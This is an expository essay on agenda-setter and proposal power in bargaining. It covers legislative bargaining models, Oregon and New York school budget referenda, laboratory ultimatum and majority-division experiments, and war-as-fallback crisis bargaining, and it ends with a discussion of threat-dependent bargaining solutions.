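One paper proves that whenever a proposal can pass without everyone's consent and the first proposal passes, the party with the highest fallback payoff never has the highest expected payoff. The party that does best may have the lowest fallback payoff or one in the middle. When students played the game, proposers tended to leave out the party with the highest fallback payoff, but that party's average earnings were not consistently lower.

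Parties may even vote for a deal that is worse for them than a breakdown. Suppose all three have fallback payoffs of 40, so there is no surplus to share, and after a rejection talks continue with probability 0.9. If the proposer needs only one other party to accept, it can win that party's vote by offering 34. The partner accepts 34 although a breakdown would give it 40, because voting no will probably lead to another round, in which it may get nothing.

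*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the party with the best fallback is the weakest. Alice, Bob and Carol have at most three rounds to divide a sum, and two votes pass a proposal. Everyone knows that Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third, and nobody minds waiting. Suppose the sum is 100 and their fallback payoffs are 10, 20 and 60. We can solve the game by working backward from the last round.

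- In round three, Carol needs one vote. Alice's costs 10 and Bob's costs 20, so Carol pays Alice 10 and keeps 90.
- In round two, Alice would get 10 by waiting and Carol would get 90. Bob pays Alice 10 and keeps 90, and Carol gets nothing.
- In round one, Bob would get 90 by waiting and Carol would get nothing. Alice offers Carol nothing, Carol accepts, and Alice keeps the full 100.

Carol ends up with nothing because her position in the last round is so strong that Bob would exclude her from a deal before they reached it. Apart from one borderline case, the result is the same for any fallback payoffs that add up to no more than the sum being divided. To find the partner who will accept the least, Alice has to work out what each of the others would get after a rejection. If she looked only at the fallback payoffs, she would choose Bob. The result also depends on Carol working out what she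 would get after a rejection.

### What the right to propose is worth

Yildirim (2007), in *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition*, measures the gain from proposing as the proposer's share minus the share a party can expect when another party proposes. If the parties are identical and the proposer is chosen at random and at no cost, the gain is 1 − δr of the surplus, where δ is the discount factor and r is the fraction of the other parties that must accept. For a given r, the gain does not depend on the number of parties. With δ = 0.9 and a surplus of 100, the right to propose is worth 55 if half of the others must accept and 10 if all of them must.

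A better chance of proposing can hurt a party, because a party that is likely to propose later can hold out for more now, and proposers may then choose a partner who will accept less. Baron and Ferejohn noticed that in a game with two rounds, the member with the highest chance of proposing can have the lowest expected payoff. Suppose three parties divide 100 over two rounds, with chances of proposing of 40%, 32% and 28% in each round. A proposal passes if one other party accepts it, and nobody minds waiting. Whoever proposes in the last round keeps all 100, so in the first round the parties would accept no less than 40, 32 and 28 respectively.

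Both of the other parties choose the 28% party as their partner because it accepts the smallest payoff. It therefore collects 28 whenever it isn't proposing, which brings its expected payoff to 39.2. The 32% party's expected payoff is 32. Neither of the others chooses the 40% party as a partner, so it gets 72 when it proposes and nothing otherwise, an average of 28.8.

The reversal depends on the deadline. With no last round and δ = 0.9, each of these three parties will vote for a proposal that gives it at least 30, and each expects 33.3. The 40% party still proposes more often, but the others choose it as a partner less often, and the two effects cancel. A party whose two rivals are equally likely to propose expects more than a third of the surplus only if its own chance of proposing exceeds about 48%.

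Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, shows how far unequal chances can go. For any voting rule in which adding supporters never makes a proposal fail, and for any degrees of patience, some set of chances makes any division of the pie the parties' expected payoffs. His most striking example has three parties, one of which is a dictator whose vote alone decides. The dictator has a δ of 3/4 and the others have a δ of 1/4, so she is also the most patient. Yet she can have an expected payoff of 1/9 while the others expect 4/9 each. Since waiting is worth only 3/4 of 1/9 to her, she accepts 1/12 whenever one of the others proposes. The proposer keeps 11/12. For the averages to work out, she must propose only about one time in 33. (Kalandrakis prints 1/36, but his equations give 1/33.)

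In another of Kalandrakis's examples, a party with a veto gets no more than the three parties without one, because it proposes 20% of the time and each of them proposes more often. He adds that voting rules still matter when the chances of proposing are fixed, but that they can't affect the division as much as those chances can. If two parties each propose half the time, no voting rule gives one of them everything. He thinks people who design constitutions, in the European Union for example, pay too much attention to voting weights and too little to who may propose.

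These models take each party's chance of proposing as given. In Yildirim's model, parties compete for it by exerting effort before each round, for example by lobbying or by hiring experts to persuade a mediator. A party's chance rises with its own effort and falls with the others', and the effort itself produces nothing. If everyone must accept a proposal, all parties gain the same amount from proposing, however patient they are. If not everyone must accept, parties that require a larger share in return for their votes gain more from proposing, because they may not get an offer when another party proposes. They therefore exert more effort.

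The extra effort may not leave them ahead. In one of Yildirim's examples with three parties and simple majority, the most patient party proposes most often, 36% of the time. But the other two never include it in their coalitions, and its expected payoff is about 12% lower than that of the second most patient party. In another example, one party finds effort slightly less burdensome than its rivals do. It proposes 36% of the time, against 34% and 30% for the others, but all three end up with the same payoff net of effort.

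The contest to propose can use up much of what the parties are bargaining over. With three identical parties, δ = 0.9 and chances of proposing proportional to effort, Yildirim's equations give combined spending of about 52 out of 100 when one other acceptance is enough. When both are needed, it is about 17, because there is less to gain from proposing. Expecting heavy spending in the next round also increases spending now. Parties accept smaller shares because they have less to look forward to, and when one other acceptance is enough, this raises the gain from proposing from 55 to 79.

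Selling the right to propose doesn't spread the surplus widely either. Ali (2015) studies an all-pay auction for that right, in which every party pays its bid whether or not it wins. When bidding costs some parties more than others, the winner shares the surplus with at most one other party, the one with the lowest bidding cost. As the time between rounds shrinks, that party gets almost the whole surplus, even when another party holds the right to propose.

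## Evidence from school budgets and laboratory experiments

Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts that a setter gets more when rejection would be worse for the responders, and that the setter keeps everything beyond the least the responders should accept. The evidence could support one prediction without the other. Oregon was a good place to test the effect of the reversion point because its school districts voted under the same rules but had very different reversions.

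### School levies in Oregon

Portland's tax base, the amount it could levy without a vote, was so high that its school board usually didn't ask voters for more. In many other districts the tax base was too low to run the schools, so they had to close if voters didn't approve a levy. Schools closed for this reason nine times between 1976 and September 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*.

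One closure was in Sandy, a small town east of Portland where four of the six lumber mills had shut down. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985) reports that voters there rejected the school board's request three times in a year. The board then cut $114,000 from the budget and warned that the schools would close if the next levy failed. It failed by 35 votes, and the schools closed three days later. Oregon's school superintendent recalled that such a warning used to be enough, because nobody could imagine a closure. Some Sandy parents said that voting no was their only way to object to what went on in the classroom. The model does not account for voters who accept a result they dislike as a protest.

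Romer and Rosenthal tested the model on Oregon's districts in *Median Voters or Budget Maximizers* (1982) and related papers. Economists usually assumed that the median voter got the budget she wanted, and they explained a district's school spending by a typical household's income, number of children and share of the tax bill. If the assumption were right, spending should not depend on the reversion, the budget that would have applied after a no vote. Romer and Rosenthal found that the equation explained spending significantly better when they added the reversion.

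Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, summarize two of the results. Districts with a reversion too low to keep the schools open spent about 15% more per student than districts where it was just high enough. Districts that held no vote spent, as a group, over 99% of the maximum allowed without one. A budget-maximising board would never spend less than that limit, whereas a board that wanted to please the median voter would sometimes do so.

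Ladha and colleagues estimate the effect of the threat of closure using 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They put the threshold for closure at a reversion of about $211 per student, when the average board proposed spending $957. Boards with reversions just below the threshold proposed spending 14.3% more than boards with reversions just above it. The equation treats all reversions below $211 alike, since the schools close whether the district can raise $50 per student or $150.

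Above the threshold, the estimates don't match the basic model. In the model, a higher reversion should lower the budget as long as the reversion is below the median voter's ideal, but a 10% higher reversion went with a budget about 1.8% higher. Romer and Rosenthal had already noted that the effect could go either way if the board doesn't know who will turn out to vote. Still, the Oregon data support a large effect of closure rather than a dollar-for-dollar effect of the reversion.

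Voters also underestimated the reversion budget. The state paid each district a grant, on average $229 per student, whether or not the levy passed, but Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters acted as if about 97% of this money didn't exist. If voters had counted the grant, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Their mistake helped the boards because a board could add the grant to its budget without lowering local taxes, and because closure looked more likely than it was.

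The result about grants may not hold for other years. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986 and found that large districts used nearly every dollar of state aid to replace local taxes. But they agree with the earlier work about the reversion point. Large districts used low tax bases and the implied threat of closure to get more money than the median voter wanted to spend.

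A board that lost a vote could try again, holding up to eight votes in some years. Of the 111 districts in 1971, 69 passed a budget on the first attempt, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Romer and Rosenthal had argued that a board should start high and come down a little each time, in case a favourable turnout lets one of the higher figures through. In practice, most boards hardly came down. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, 16 asked for the same amount again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues also found no clear sign that a heavier defeat led to a bigger cut.

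Voters did respond to the size of the request. By the same estimates, asking for $50 per student too much lowered the expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%. Yet most of the second requests passed. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out as closure approached, and that some opponents changed their minds. They mention a Michigan district that rejected a budget and then passed it unchanged, apparently because more women with school-age children voted. If this is right, a board that can ask repeatedly may not need to lower its request, because each failed vote makes the reversion more frightening.

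### The 1987 safety net

A comparison between districts can mislead if the reversion depends on what voters want. Oregon's voters could approve a new, larger tax base for their district. The Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985) counts about 30 districts that operated within their base in 1978–79 and 171 in 1985–86. A high reversion may therefore reflect voters' support for school spending. That would make boards' gains from a low reversion look smaller than they were, and it could explain why budgets above the threshold rose with the reversion.

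A reform avoids much of this problem, because it changes the reversion point while the voters and the schools stay mostly the same. In May 1987, 55.5% of Oregon voters approved an amendment that let every district levy as much for operations as it had the previous year without a new vote. According to the ballot title, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*, a board facing closure had to use this power and adjust its budget to keep standard schools open. Ten years earlier, voters had rejected a more generous version by more than two to one. It would have let a district raise the previous year's levy by 6% after two failed votes.

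The new reversion, set by the state, made the most difference to districts with a low tax base. A district whose base already covered its costs was in much the same position as before. Corcoran and colleagues found that the safety net, which lasted in this form until 1990, sharply limited the ability of boards in low-base districts to win approval for relatively large budgets. This suggests that voters' demand for expensive schools was not the only reason these districts had been spending more, since boards could then have passed the same budgets without the threat of closure.

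Newspaper reports from the time fit this finding. In the 1971 sample, every district that held a vote eventually passed a budget. But The Christian Science Monitor reported that in the first autumn of the safety net, 37 of the state's 304 districts were operating on the reversion budget. In Hillsboro, voters turned down a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and all funding for sports. The model likewise predicts that the reversion stays in place when it is close to what the median voter wants.

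Critics soon called the measure the "safety noose". *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reports that 48 districts were on the safety net by 1989. One of them, in Josephine County, had $800,000 less than it had two years before and no teachers of music, art or physical education. The guarantee covered only the previous year's levy, so it bought less as costs rose. Voters in such a district no longer faced closure, but rejecting a levy could still be painful.

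The reform started everywhere at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes in Oregon. The state's poor timber economy and years of growing resistance to higher school taxes may explain some of the boards' difficulty in passing budgets after 1987. Still, the reform and the earlier comparison have different weaknesses, and both indicate that boards got more from voters when a failed vote would close the schools.

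### A milder reversion in New York

In New York State, school districts outside the cities had to hold at least one vote on their budget each year. If the vote failed, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget, which kept the schools open but might leave out things like sports against other schools. Romer and colleagues studied 544 of these districts in 1975–76. The first vote failed in 142 of them, and 60 ended up on contingency budgets.

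Those 60 districts did not spend noticeably less than the rest, which is consistent with the setter model. A contingency budget slightly above the median voter's ideal stays in place, while one slightly below it lets the board pass a budget slightly above the ideal, so spending is about the same in both cases.

Romer and colleagues could not observe what the contingency budget would have been in districts that passed their proposals, so they looked at vote margins. A board that proposes the largest budget voters will pass should win with barely more than half the votes in any district. A board that proposes the median voter's preferred budget should usually win by more, and its margin should depend on how much voters disagree.

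On average, 63% of voters approved the budget on the first vote. Small districts tended to pass their budgets by overwhelming margins, while the vote in large districts was nearly even. The estimated yes vote is 65% in a district with 500 students, 54.6% in one of average size (3,179 students) and 43.7% in one with 20,000. So the boards of large districts seem to maximise their budgets, while those of small districts seem to propose what the median voter wants.

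But larger districts probably also contain a wider range of opinion, so even the median voter's favourite budget may pass only narrowly. Romer and colleagues conclude that this wider range accounts for most of the effect of size. The difference in spending is also modest. A district with 10,000 students spent about 9.6% more per student than an otherwise similar one with 1,000.

The second votes are better evidence of hard bargaining. When a board tried again after a defeat, the average yes vote was about 50% in both small and large districts. If the board had wanted to give the median voter what she liked and had only misjudged her, it should have come back with a budget that passed easily. The close second votes suggest that the boards that lost a first vote were the ones asking for as much as they could get.

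### Final offers in the laboratory

A researcher can't observe how much each voter would pay to keep a school open. In a laboratory, the researcher sets the payoffs and can therefore measure how much of the surplus a proposer takes.

The simplest test is the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. It puts two people in the position of the carpenter and an electrician who has no other work. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) pooled the results of 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused about 16% of offers.

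Adding a second round of offers has had mixed effects. Agranov and colleagues recount that in a 1985 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, people who made the opening offer in a two-round game behaved more selfishly than those in a one-round game. A few years later, Güth and Tietz raised the stakes and found that the theory failed in every version of the game they tried.

Eavey and Miller (1984), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, challenged the setter model with experiments in which a group voted on proposals from a setter with a monopoly over the agenda. The setter could use its monopoly to bargain with the voters but, contrary to Niskanen's model, could not impose its favourite outcome on them. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, then tested competing proposals in three-person committees and found that duplicating a bureau is not enough to solve the problem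 of monopoly.

People don't always punish someone who exploits control of the agenda. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports an experiment in which a committee voted on a known series of proposals and a chair chose the order. The chair had less power than an agenda setter because the chair could not decide what the proposals contained. Chairs arranged the order in their own favour, and the other members did little to punish them. Chairs later returned others' support more often than ordinary members did, which Fischbacher and Schudy give as the reason there was so little punishment.

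With three people and majority rule, a proposer also has to choose a partner. Agranov and colleagues report that Diermeier and Gailmard (2006) found that proposers in a single-round game had only a slight tendency to choose the person with the lower fallback. The students in Miller, Montero and Vanberg's game took more account of the fallbacks.

### When it is hard to tell who is weak

Agranov and colleagues had groups of three students divide a prize by majority vote in games of one, two and three rounds. The students came from the University of California at Irvine and from Caltech, where students score higher in mathematics.

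In the one-round game, the proposer and one responder each had a fallback payoff of 5% of the prize, and the other responder had a fallback of 90%. In theory, the proposer should give 5% to the responder with the low fallback and keep 95%.

In the two-round game, the two people who would propose each had a fallback of 5%, and the third person had 90%. Here the third person is the weak one, like Carol in the earlier example, because the second proposer would leave them out. In theory, the first proposer can therefore keep the whole prize.

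In the three-round game, all the fallback payoffs were zero, and everyone knew one round ahead who would propose next. The first proposer should again be able to keep everything, with the support of the person who won't propose in round two. The shorter games were meant to show how people would play the longer one if they had already worked out its last rounds.

The table gives the results, in percent, for the later matches of each session, when the students had some practice. The three-round results are for games in which someone else would propose next. A split counts as equal if everyone included in the proposal gets about the same amount, even if one person is left out.

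| Rounds | Predicted share for the proposer | Average share proposers asked for when they chose the weak partner: Caltech | Same: Irvine | Equal splits among all proposals: Caltech | Same: Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 77 | 70 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | 100 | 69 | 56 | 25 | 51 |
| 3 | 100 | just over 50 | just over 50 | 60 | 83 |

Proposers asked for less in the longer games, though they should do at least as well in them as in the shorter ones. They also got worse at choosing the weak partner. At Caltech, every proposer who sought a single partner in the one-round game chose the weak one. The figure fell to 88% with two rounds and 75% with three. At Irvine it was 99% with one round and not much above 50% with three.

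Responders also took less account of their own position in the three-round games. In one-round games, responders in a stronger position were much more likely to refuse a given share. This difference was smaller in the three-round games at Caltech and disappeared in those at Irvine.

In some of the three-round games at Irvine, as in Baron and Ferejohn's model, nobody knew in advance who would propose next. In theory, the first proposer keeps 67% of the prize in such a game, and 100% if everyone knows who will propose next. First proposers actually averaged between 41% and 44% of the prize in accepted proposals, regardless of what players knew about the next round.

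### Why proposers take less than predicted

Fear of rejection explains most of the gap in the one-round games. Agranov and colleagues estimate that weak partners at Caltech refused about 40% of the time when offered 10% of the prize, twice their fallback payoff, and less than 20% of the time when offered 24%. Given these refusal rates, a Caltech proposer would earn the most by asking to keep 76%, and the average request to a weak partner was 77%. At Irvine, the best request was 73% and the average was 70%.

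Responders who refuse clearly want a reasonable share for themselves, but there is little sign that they care about equality in general. In the one-round games, the inequality of a proposal had no measurable effect on a responder's vote after controlling for her own share. Most proposals gave one of the three people almost nothing. Güth and van Damme (1998) found something similar in a game where one responder had a veto and the other had no say. Proposers made their offers to the responder with the veto, and the other got very little.

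Generosity still explains some of the gap. About three in ten one-round proposals at Irvine gave something to all three people, although the proposer needed only one other vote. These proposals earned on average about 73% of what the best proposal would have. Some proposers may have believed that including everyone made a proposal more likely to pass, but the voting results did not support this belief.

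A fixed taste for fairness can't explain why proposers asked for less as the games got longer. Agranov and colleagues put this down to complexity, and they show how a selfish proposer could arrive at an equal split. Suppose she has no idea what her partner will accept, so she thinks the partner's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100% of the prize. An offer of s then succeeds with probability s. If she expects to get d after a rejection, her expected payoff is

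s(1 − s) + (1 − s)d = (1 − s)(s + d),

which is highest at s = (1 − d)/2. If she expects nothing after a rejection, she should offer half. If she expects 20% of the prize, she should offer 40% and keep 60%.

Equal splits were also attractive to proposers in the three-round games because responders at both universities became less likely to accept a proposal the more unequal it was, even if their own share stayed the same. Agranov and colleagues interpret this as people falling back on fairness when they can't tell how strong their position is. Given these votes, proposers who asked for about half were close to the best they could do, which was 53% at Caltech and 51% at Irvine.

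Proposers took less than predicted in these experiments even though the players did not talk to each other. When Agranov and Tergiman (2014) let committee members send each other messages before the proposal, proposers kept more than they did without messages. Under majority rule, members who fear being left out have a reason to tell the proposer that they would accept less. Eavey and Miller's setters, by contrast, bargained with their committees and did not get the outcome they wanted, so the effect of talking probably depends on whether the responders compete with each other or act together.

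The evidence supports the predicted effect of the reversion better than the prediction that the proposer captures the whole surplus. Students at Irvine responded to the reversion even when it was a poor guide to bargaining strength. In the two-round game, nearly two-thirds of their offers to a single partner went to the person with the 5% fallback, who would propose next and was actually the stronger of the two. The size of the effect is harder to predict, since Oregon's budgets jumped where a failed vote meant closure but did not fall steadily as the reversion rose above the level that meant closure.

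The close votes in Oregon and in New York's larger districts show that the boards asked for about as much as voters would approve. They don't establish full capture, because voters may refuse a budget that would leave them better off than the reversion. The people of Sandy apparently did so, and responders in the laboratory often turned down a small gain when the proposer wanted nearly everything.

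## Threats and conflict as the fallback

In the models so far, a law or a client's deadline fixes what happens after a rejection. In a dispute between two states, the reversion point may be war, and either side can change how that war would go by arming itself or finding allies. A party can then get a better deal by making the fallback worse for the other side.

### War as the alternative to a deal

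*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting has a cost of c_A for A and c_B for B, measured in the same units as the territory. If both states are risk-neutral, A's fallback payoff is p − c_A and B's is 1 − p − c_B.

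Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. If A makes a single final offer, it demands p + c_B, which leaves B with only what it expects from fighting. If B makes the offer, A gets p − c_A. The difference, c_A + c_B, is the surplus from an agreement.

With p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.4 to either side. A gets 0.6 if it proposes and 0.4 if B does, so the proposal right is worth 0.2, the combined cost of the war they avoid. It would be worth less if war had lower costs, or if the two sides had agreed to replace war with a less destructive procedure. A's share can't exceed 1, the whole territory, even when p + c_B does. If A were 95% likely to win, for example, p + c_B would be 1.05.

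Which weapons are worth buying depends on who proposes. Suppose A buys missiles that don't improve its chance of winning but raise B's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2. If A proposes, its share rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If B proposes, A still gets 0.4 and has wasted its money. Shelters that cut A's own cost of war from 0.1 to 0.05 raise its share from 0.4 to 0.45 if B proposes, but don't change its share if A proposes. Weapons that raise A's chance of winning help it in both cases. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* similarly finds threats widely useful because they can strengthen a state's bottom line and so get it a better deal within the range that both sides prefer to war.

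If A doesn't know B's costs, it may choose to risk a war. Suppose A thinks c_B is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. B would certainly accept a demand of 0.5. A demand of 0.55 leads to war a quarter of the time, but it gives A an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5125, the highest of any demand. A therefore demands 0.55, even though both sides would prefer some peaceful division to war whatever B's costs are.

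B can't remove the risk just by telling A its own costs. As Fearon explains, if a particular announcement led A to demand less, B would make it whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German secretary of state, Jagow, had already written that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

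This may partly depend on the assumption of a single final offer. Trager (2013), in *How the Scope of a Demand Conveys Resolve*, finds that a high demand can convince an adversary that a state is willing to fight, provided both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict. But in the one-offer game, the proposer takes all of those benefits.

### When refusal leaves the existing division in place

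In Fearon's one-offer model, A moves first by taking territory, and B then either lets A keep it or fights to get it back. A's original share, q, doesn't affect the result, since A takes enough to bring its total share to p + c_B.

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) assumes instead that the division changes only if both sides agree or one of them attacks. If B refuses a demand, A still has q. A's threat to fight is credible only if its payoff from war, p − c_A, is greater than q. B's threat is credible only if q is greater than p + c_B. These conditions can't both hold, so at most one side is "dissatisfied", Powell's term for a state that prefers war to the existing division.

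The table compares the two models for p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1.

| A's existing share | A's share if it can take territory first | A's share if changes need agreement | Who can credibly threaten war if changes need agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | B |

Suppose A has 0.5 of the land and says it will attack unless B hands over another 0.1. B can ignore this, because war would leave A with only 0.4. But if A's troops have already occupied the extra land, B would have to start the war to get it back. B still has 0.4 and war is worth 0.4 to B, so B gives in. By occupying the land, A has changed what happens if nobody acts further.

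In Powell's model, two states take turns making offers and can continue indefinitely, yet the state that is content with the existing division has a setter's advantage. Suppose A has 0.3, B has 0.7, and a payoff one round later is worth 90% as much as one now. B offers 0.4, exactly what A expects from war. A could refuse and ask for more, but B would agree to at most 0.39, because it could instead keep its 0.7 for another round and then offer 0.4 again. A does better by fighting immediately than by making a counteroffer, so it either accepts B's offer or fights, which makes the offer effectively final.

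Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996) extends the argument to other bargainers who can try to impose a settlement at a cost, such as a party that can bring down a coalition government or an interest group that can call a popular vote. In a lawsuit, only the plaintiff can expect to gain from a trial, so the defendant has the advantage. Suppose a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff expects to gain $50,000 from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose $70,000. The defendant offers $50,000 and keeps the whole $20,000 that the two sides save by settling. Powell also finds that, if both bargainers are patient, the risk of a breakdown is about the same whoever makes the first offer.

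The two models also differ on when war is likely. In the example with hidden costs, A's demand rises and falls with p, so the risk stays at 25% as long as the demand is below the ceiling. In Powell's model, the risk depends on how far the existing division is from the one each side expects a war to produce. If A already has 0.5 and changes need agreement, the risk in the hidden-costs example is zero, since neither side can expect to gain by fighting, whatever B's costs are.

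### How much the procedure matters

In almost all models of crises, either the first offer succeeds or war follows. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out that most of these models let the second state only accept the offer or fight. The prediction might therefore be an artefact of the one-offer procedure.

In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) study bargaining in which B knows how well it would do in a war and A doesn't. The two sides may make offers in any order, withdraw them, or talk before and during the bargaining. Fey and Kenkel prove that for any equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random, some final offer by A would lead to the same division and the same chance of war.

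B gets the same terms in any settlement, however strong it is, because a weak B would copy anything a strong B did to get better terms. B fights if it expects more from war than from those terms and otherwise settles, just as it would if it faced a final offer.

The procedure can still affect which terms A offers. In the example with hidden costs, A's best final offer was to demand 0.55, with a 25% risk of war. If the two sides instead take turns making offers, with δ = 0.9 and no benefits to either side until they agree, then by Fey and Kenkel's formula A asks for about 0.526, the same share as in the earlier street-market bargaining, and the risk of war falls to about 13%. If both sides state their demands at the same time, there are many equilibria, with different risks of war.

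So the proposal right still has value under the theorem. When A knows B's costs, A's final offer could be any peaceful division that gives it between 0.4 and 0.6, but A would only offer the one that gives it 0.6.

Fey and Kenkel show that if A can choose the procedure, it can't do better than an ultimatum, even if it can make another offer after a refusal. If B knew that A would improve its offer, B would refuse the first one however weak B was. A would then learn nothing about B's strength from the refusal and would have no reason to improve the offer.

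The theorem assumes that bargaining doesn't change how costly the war would be, so it doesn't cover cases where a party makes the fallback worse during the talks. It also leaves out procedures in which talks may break down by chance, although an ultimatum is still A's best choice among those. Fey and Kenkel also note that Leventoglu and Tarar found delayed settlements in a model where both sides keep their existing shares while they bargain.

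Fey and Kenkel also looked at 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. War broke out in eight of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13%) and in 49 of the 344 without one (14%). These similar rates fit their prediction that states choose procedures that are as good for them as an ultimatum, but there were too few wars to rule out a sizeable effect. The data also don't show what would happen if a mediator or a rule imposed one procedure on everyone.

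### Setters who reward and punish

In the basic setter model, a majority never votes for a proposal it likes less than the reversion. Dahm and Glazer (2015) argue in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* that this understates the power of a setter who will make another proposal later.

In their example, a setter without a vote makes one proposal to three legislators in each of two periods. Each proposal taxes every legislator a third of a dollar and divides the dollar raised. If fewer than two legislators vote yes, there is no tax and no spending.

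In the second period, the setter gives two legislators a third of a dollar each, so that they break even, and keeps the remaining third. The excluded legislator loses a third. If the setter did the same in the first period, it would make about $0.67 in total.

Instead, in the first period the setter proposes to keep the whole dollar and warns that anyone who votes no will be left out next time. If the other two vote yes, a legislator who votes no can't stop the proposal and will certainly be excluded in the second period. If she votes yes, she has a two-thirds chance of being included. All three vote yes, and the setter makes about $1.33 over the two periods. If they don't discount the future, each legislator expects to lose about $0.44, though none would have lost anything if they had rejected both proposals.

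The second-period benefit the legislators compete for can be tiny compared with what they give up. In an example from an earlier draft by Dahm and Glazer, *How an Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (2012), each of 100 legislators pays the setter $10,000 in the first period for a chance to come out $1 ahead in the second.

The setter benefits because no single vote decides the outcome. Suppose two of the three legislators intend to vote no, so either could pass the proposal by switching. To be sure of winning them over in the first period, the setter has to pay each legislator (2 − δ)/6. If the legislators don't discount the future (δ = 1), that is a sixth of a dollar each, and the setter still makes about $0.83 over the two periods.

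The threat is believable because the setter loses nothing by carrying it out, since no legislator's vote requires a larger offer than another's. If their fallback payoffs differed, as in the division games above, this would not hold. In the last period, the setter would want to include the legislators who would accept the smallest offers, regardless of how they had voted before.

The threat disappears if the second proposal must pass unanimously, because the setter then can't leave anyone out. It also disappears if the first period's policy automatically continues in the second. If the game may go on for many rounds, the legislators can agree to reject every exploitative proposal and punish anyone who doesn't. A secret ballot may not protect them, because if some legislators might be replaced between periods, the setter can threaten to favour the newcomers unless the first vote is unanimous.

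Dahm and Glazer's historical example is Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, who reportedly refused to schedule bills that disloyal members wanted. He didn't punish all his opponents, but in the model even a small chance of punishment can be enough. They also cite the large majorities by which Congress often passes bills, though they admit they have no data on whether those bills benefited the setter.

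A setter may also try to go ahead after a rejection. Suppose the residents' association rejects the manager's proposal when the reversion is $40,000, and he tries to spend $90,000 anyway. If he has an even chance of succeeding, the median member, who wants $50,000, can expect the budget to be $25,000 from her ideal. She would therefore accept a budget of up to $75,000, compared with $60,000 if he had to respect the vote.

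Bowen, Hwang and Krasa (2022), in *Personal Power Dynamics in Bargaining*, study an agenda setter who faces the same responder on one issue after another. The chance that she can impose her ideal policy depends on her "personal power", which both sides learn about as a deadlock continues. They compromise when they think her power is moderate, and reach deadlock when they think it is very high or very low. Difficult issues can lead to more compromise, because they give both sides a reason to avoid testing her power.

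### Threats as disagreement points

Some theorists look for a fair rule for dividing the surplus over the disagreement point, another name for the reversion point. If the parties choose that point themselves, such a rule can reward them for making threats.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor discusses this problem in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* for the CoCo value, a rule for parties who can pay each other. Each side says what it will do if the talks fail. The two then do whatever earns the most in total and split the gain over that fallback equally. Because both expect the equal split, each does best by naming the action that maximises its own payoff minus the other's.

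If you gain the ability to do something that you don't care about but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, this rule gives you $500. A setter with a final offer and a believable threat could get the whole $1,000. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent worse ways of hurting other people, even if nobody ever uses them.

Diffractor objects that a party names such an action only because it expects the other side to give in. Suppose A and B each hold half of the territory, p is 0.5, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.3. War would leave A with 0.4 and B with 0.2. If A threatens war and they split the surplus of 0.4 equally, A gets 0.6. But if the talks failed, A would do better to keep its 0.5 than to attack, so in Powell's model B could ignore the threat.

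According to Diffractor, the flaw is the assumption that having more options can never leave a party worse off. In a game of chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel can't swerve, so a sensible opponent will swerve. If the driver has a wheel, the opponent can demand that he sometimes swerve too. Paying someone who can't avoid doing harm may make sense, but that doesn't justify paying someone who could easily do something else.

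Diffractor suggests using a fallback in which each side's action is the best response to the other's, and splitting the surplus from there. In the territorial example, neither side attacks and A keeps 0.5. But if each side expects the other to attack, war is also an equilibrium, because neither can prevent it alone. Diffractor acknowledges that many such fallbacks may exist with no principled way to choose among them, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two parties.

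One reply in the comments is that the objection assumes agents decide what to do only after the talks have failed. Under updateless and functional decision theory, an agent instead chooses a whole policy according to its results, including how others respond to it. A policy of carrying out the threat may then be best, because it can prevent the talks from failing. This explains why an agent might make a threat in earnest, but not why the other side should give in, since a policy of never giving in to threats can be justified in the same way. If A can foresee that B will refuse, A gains nothing from the threat and loses 0.1 by carrying it out.

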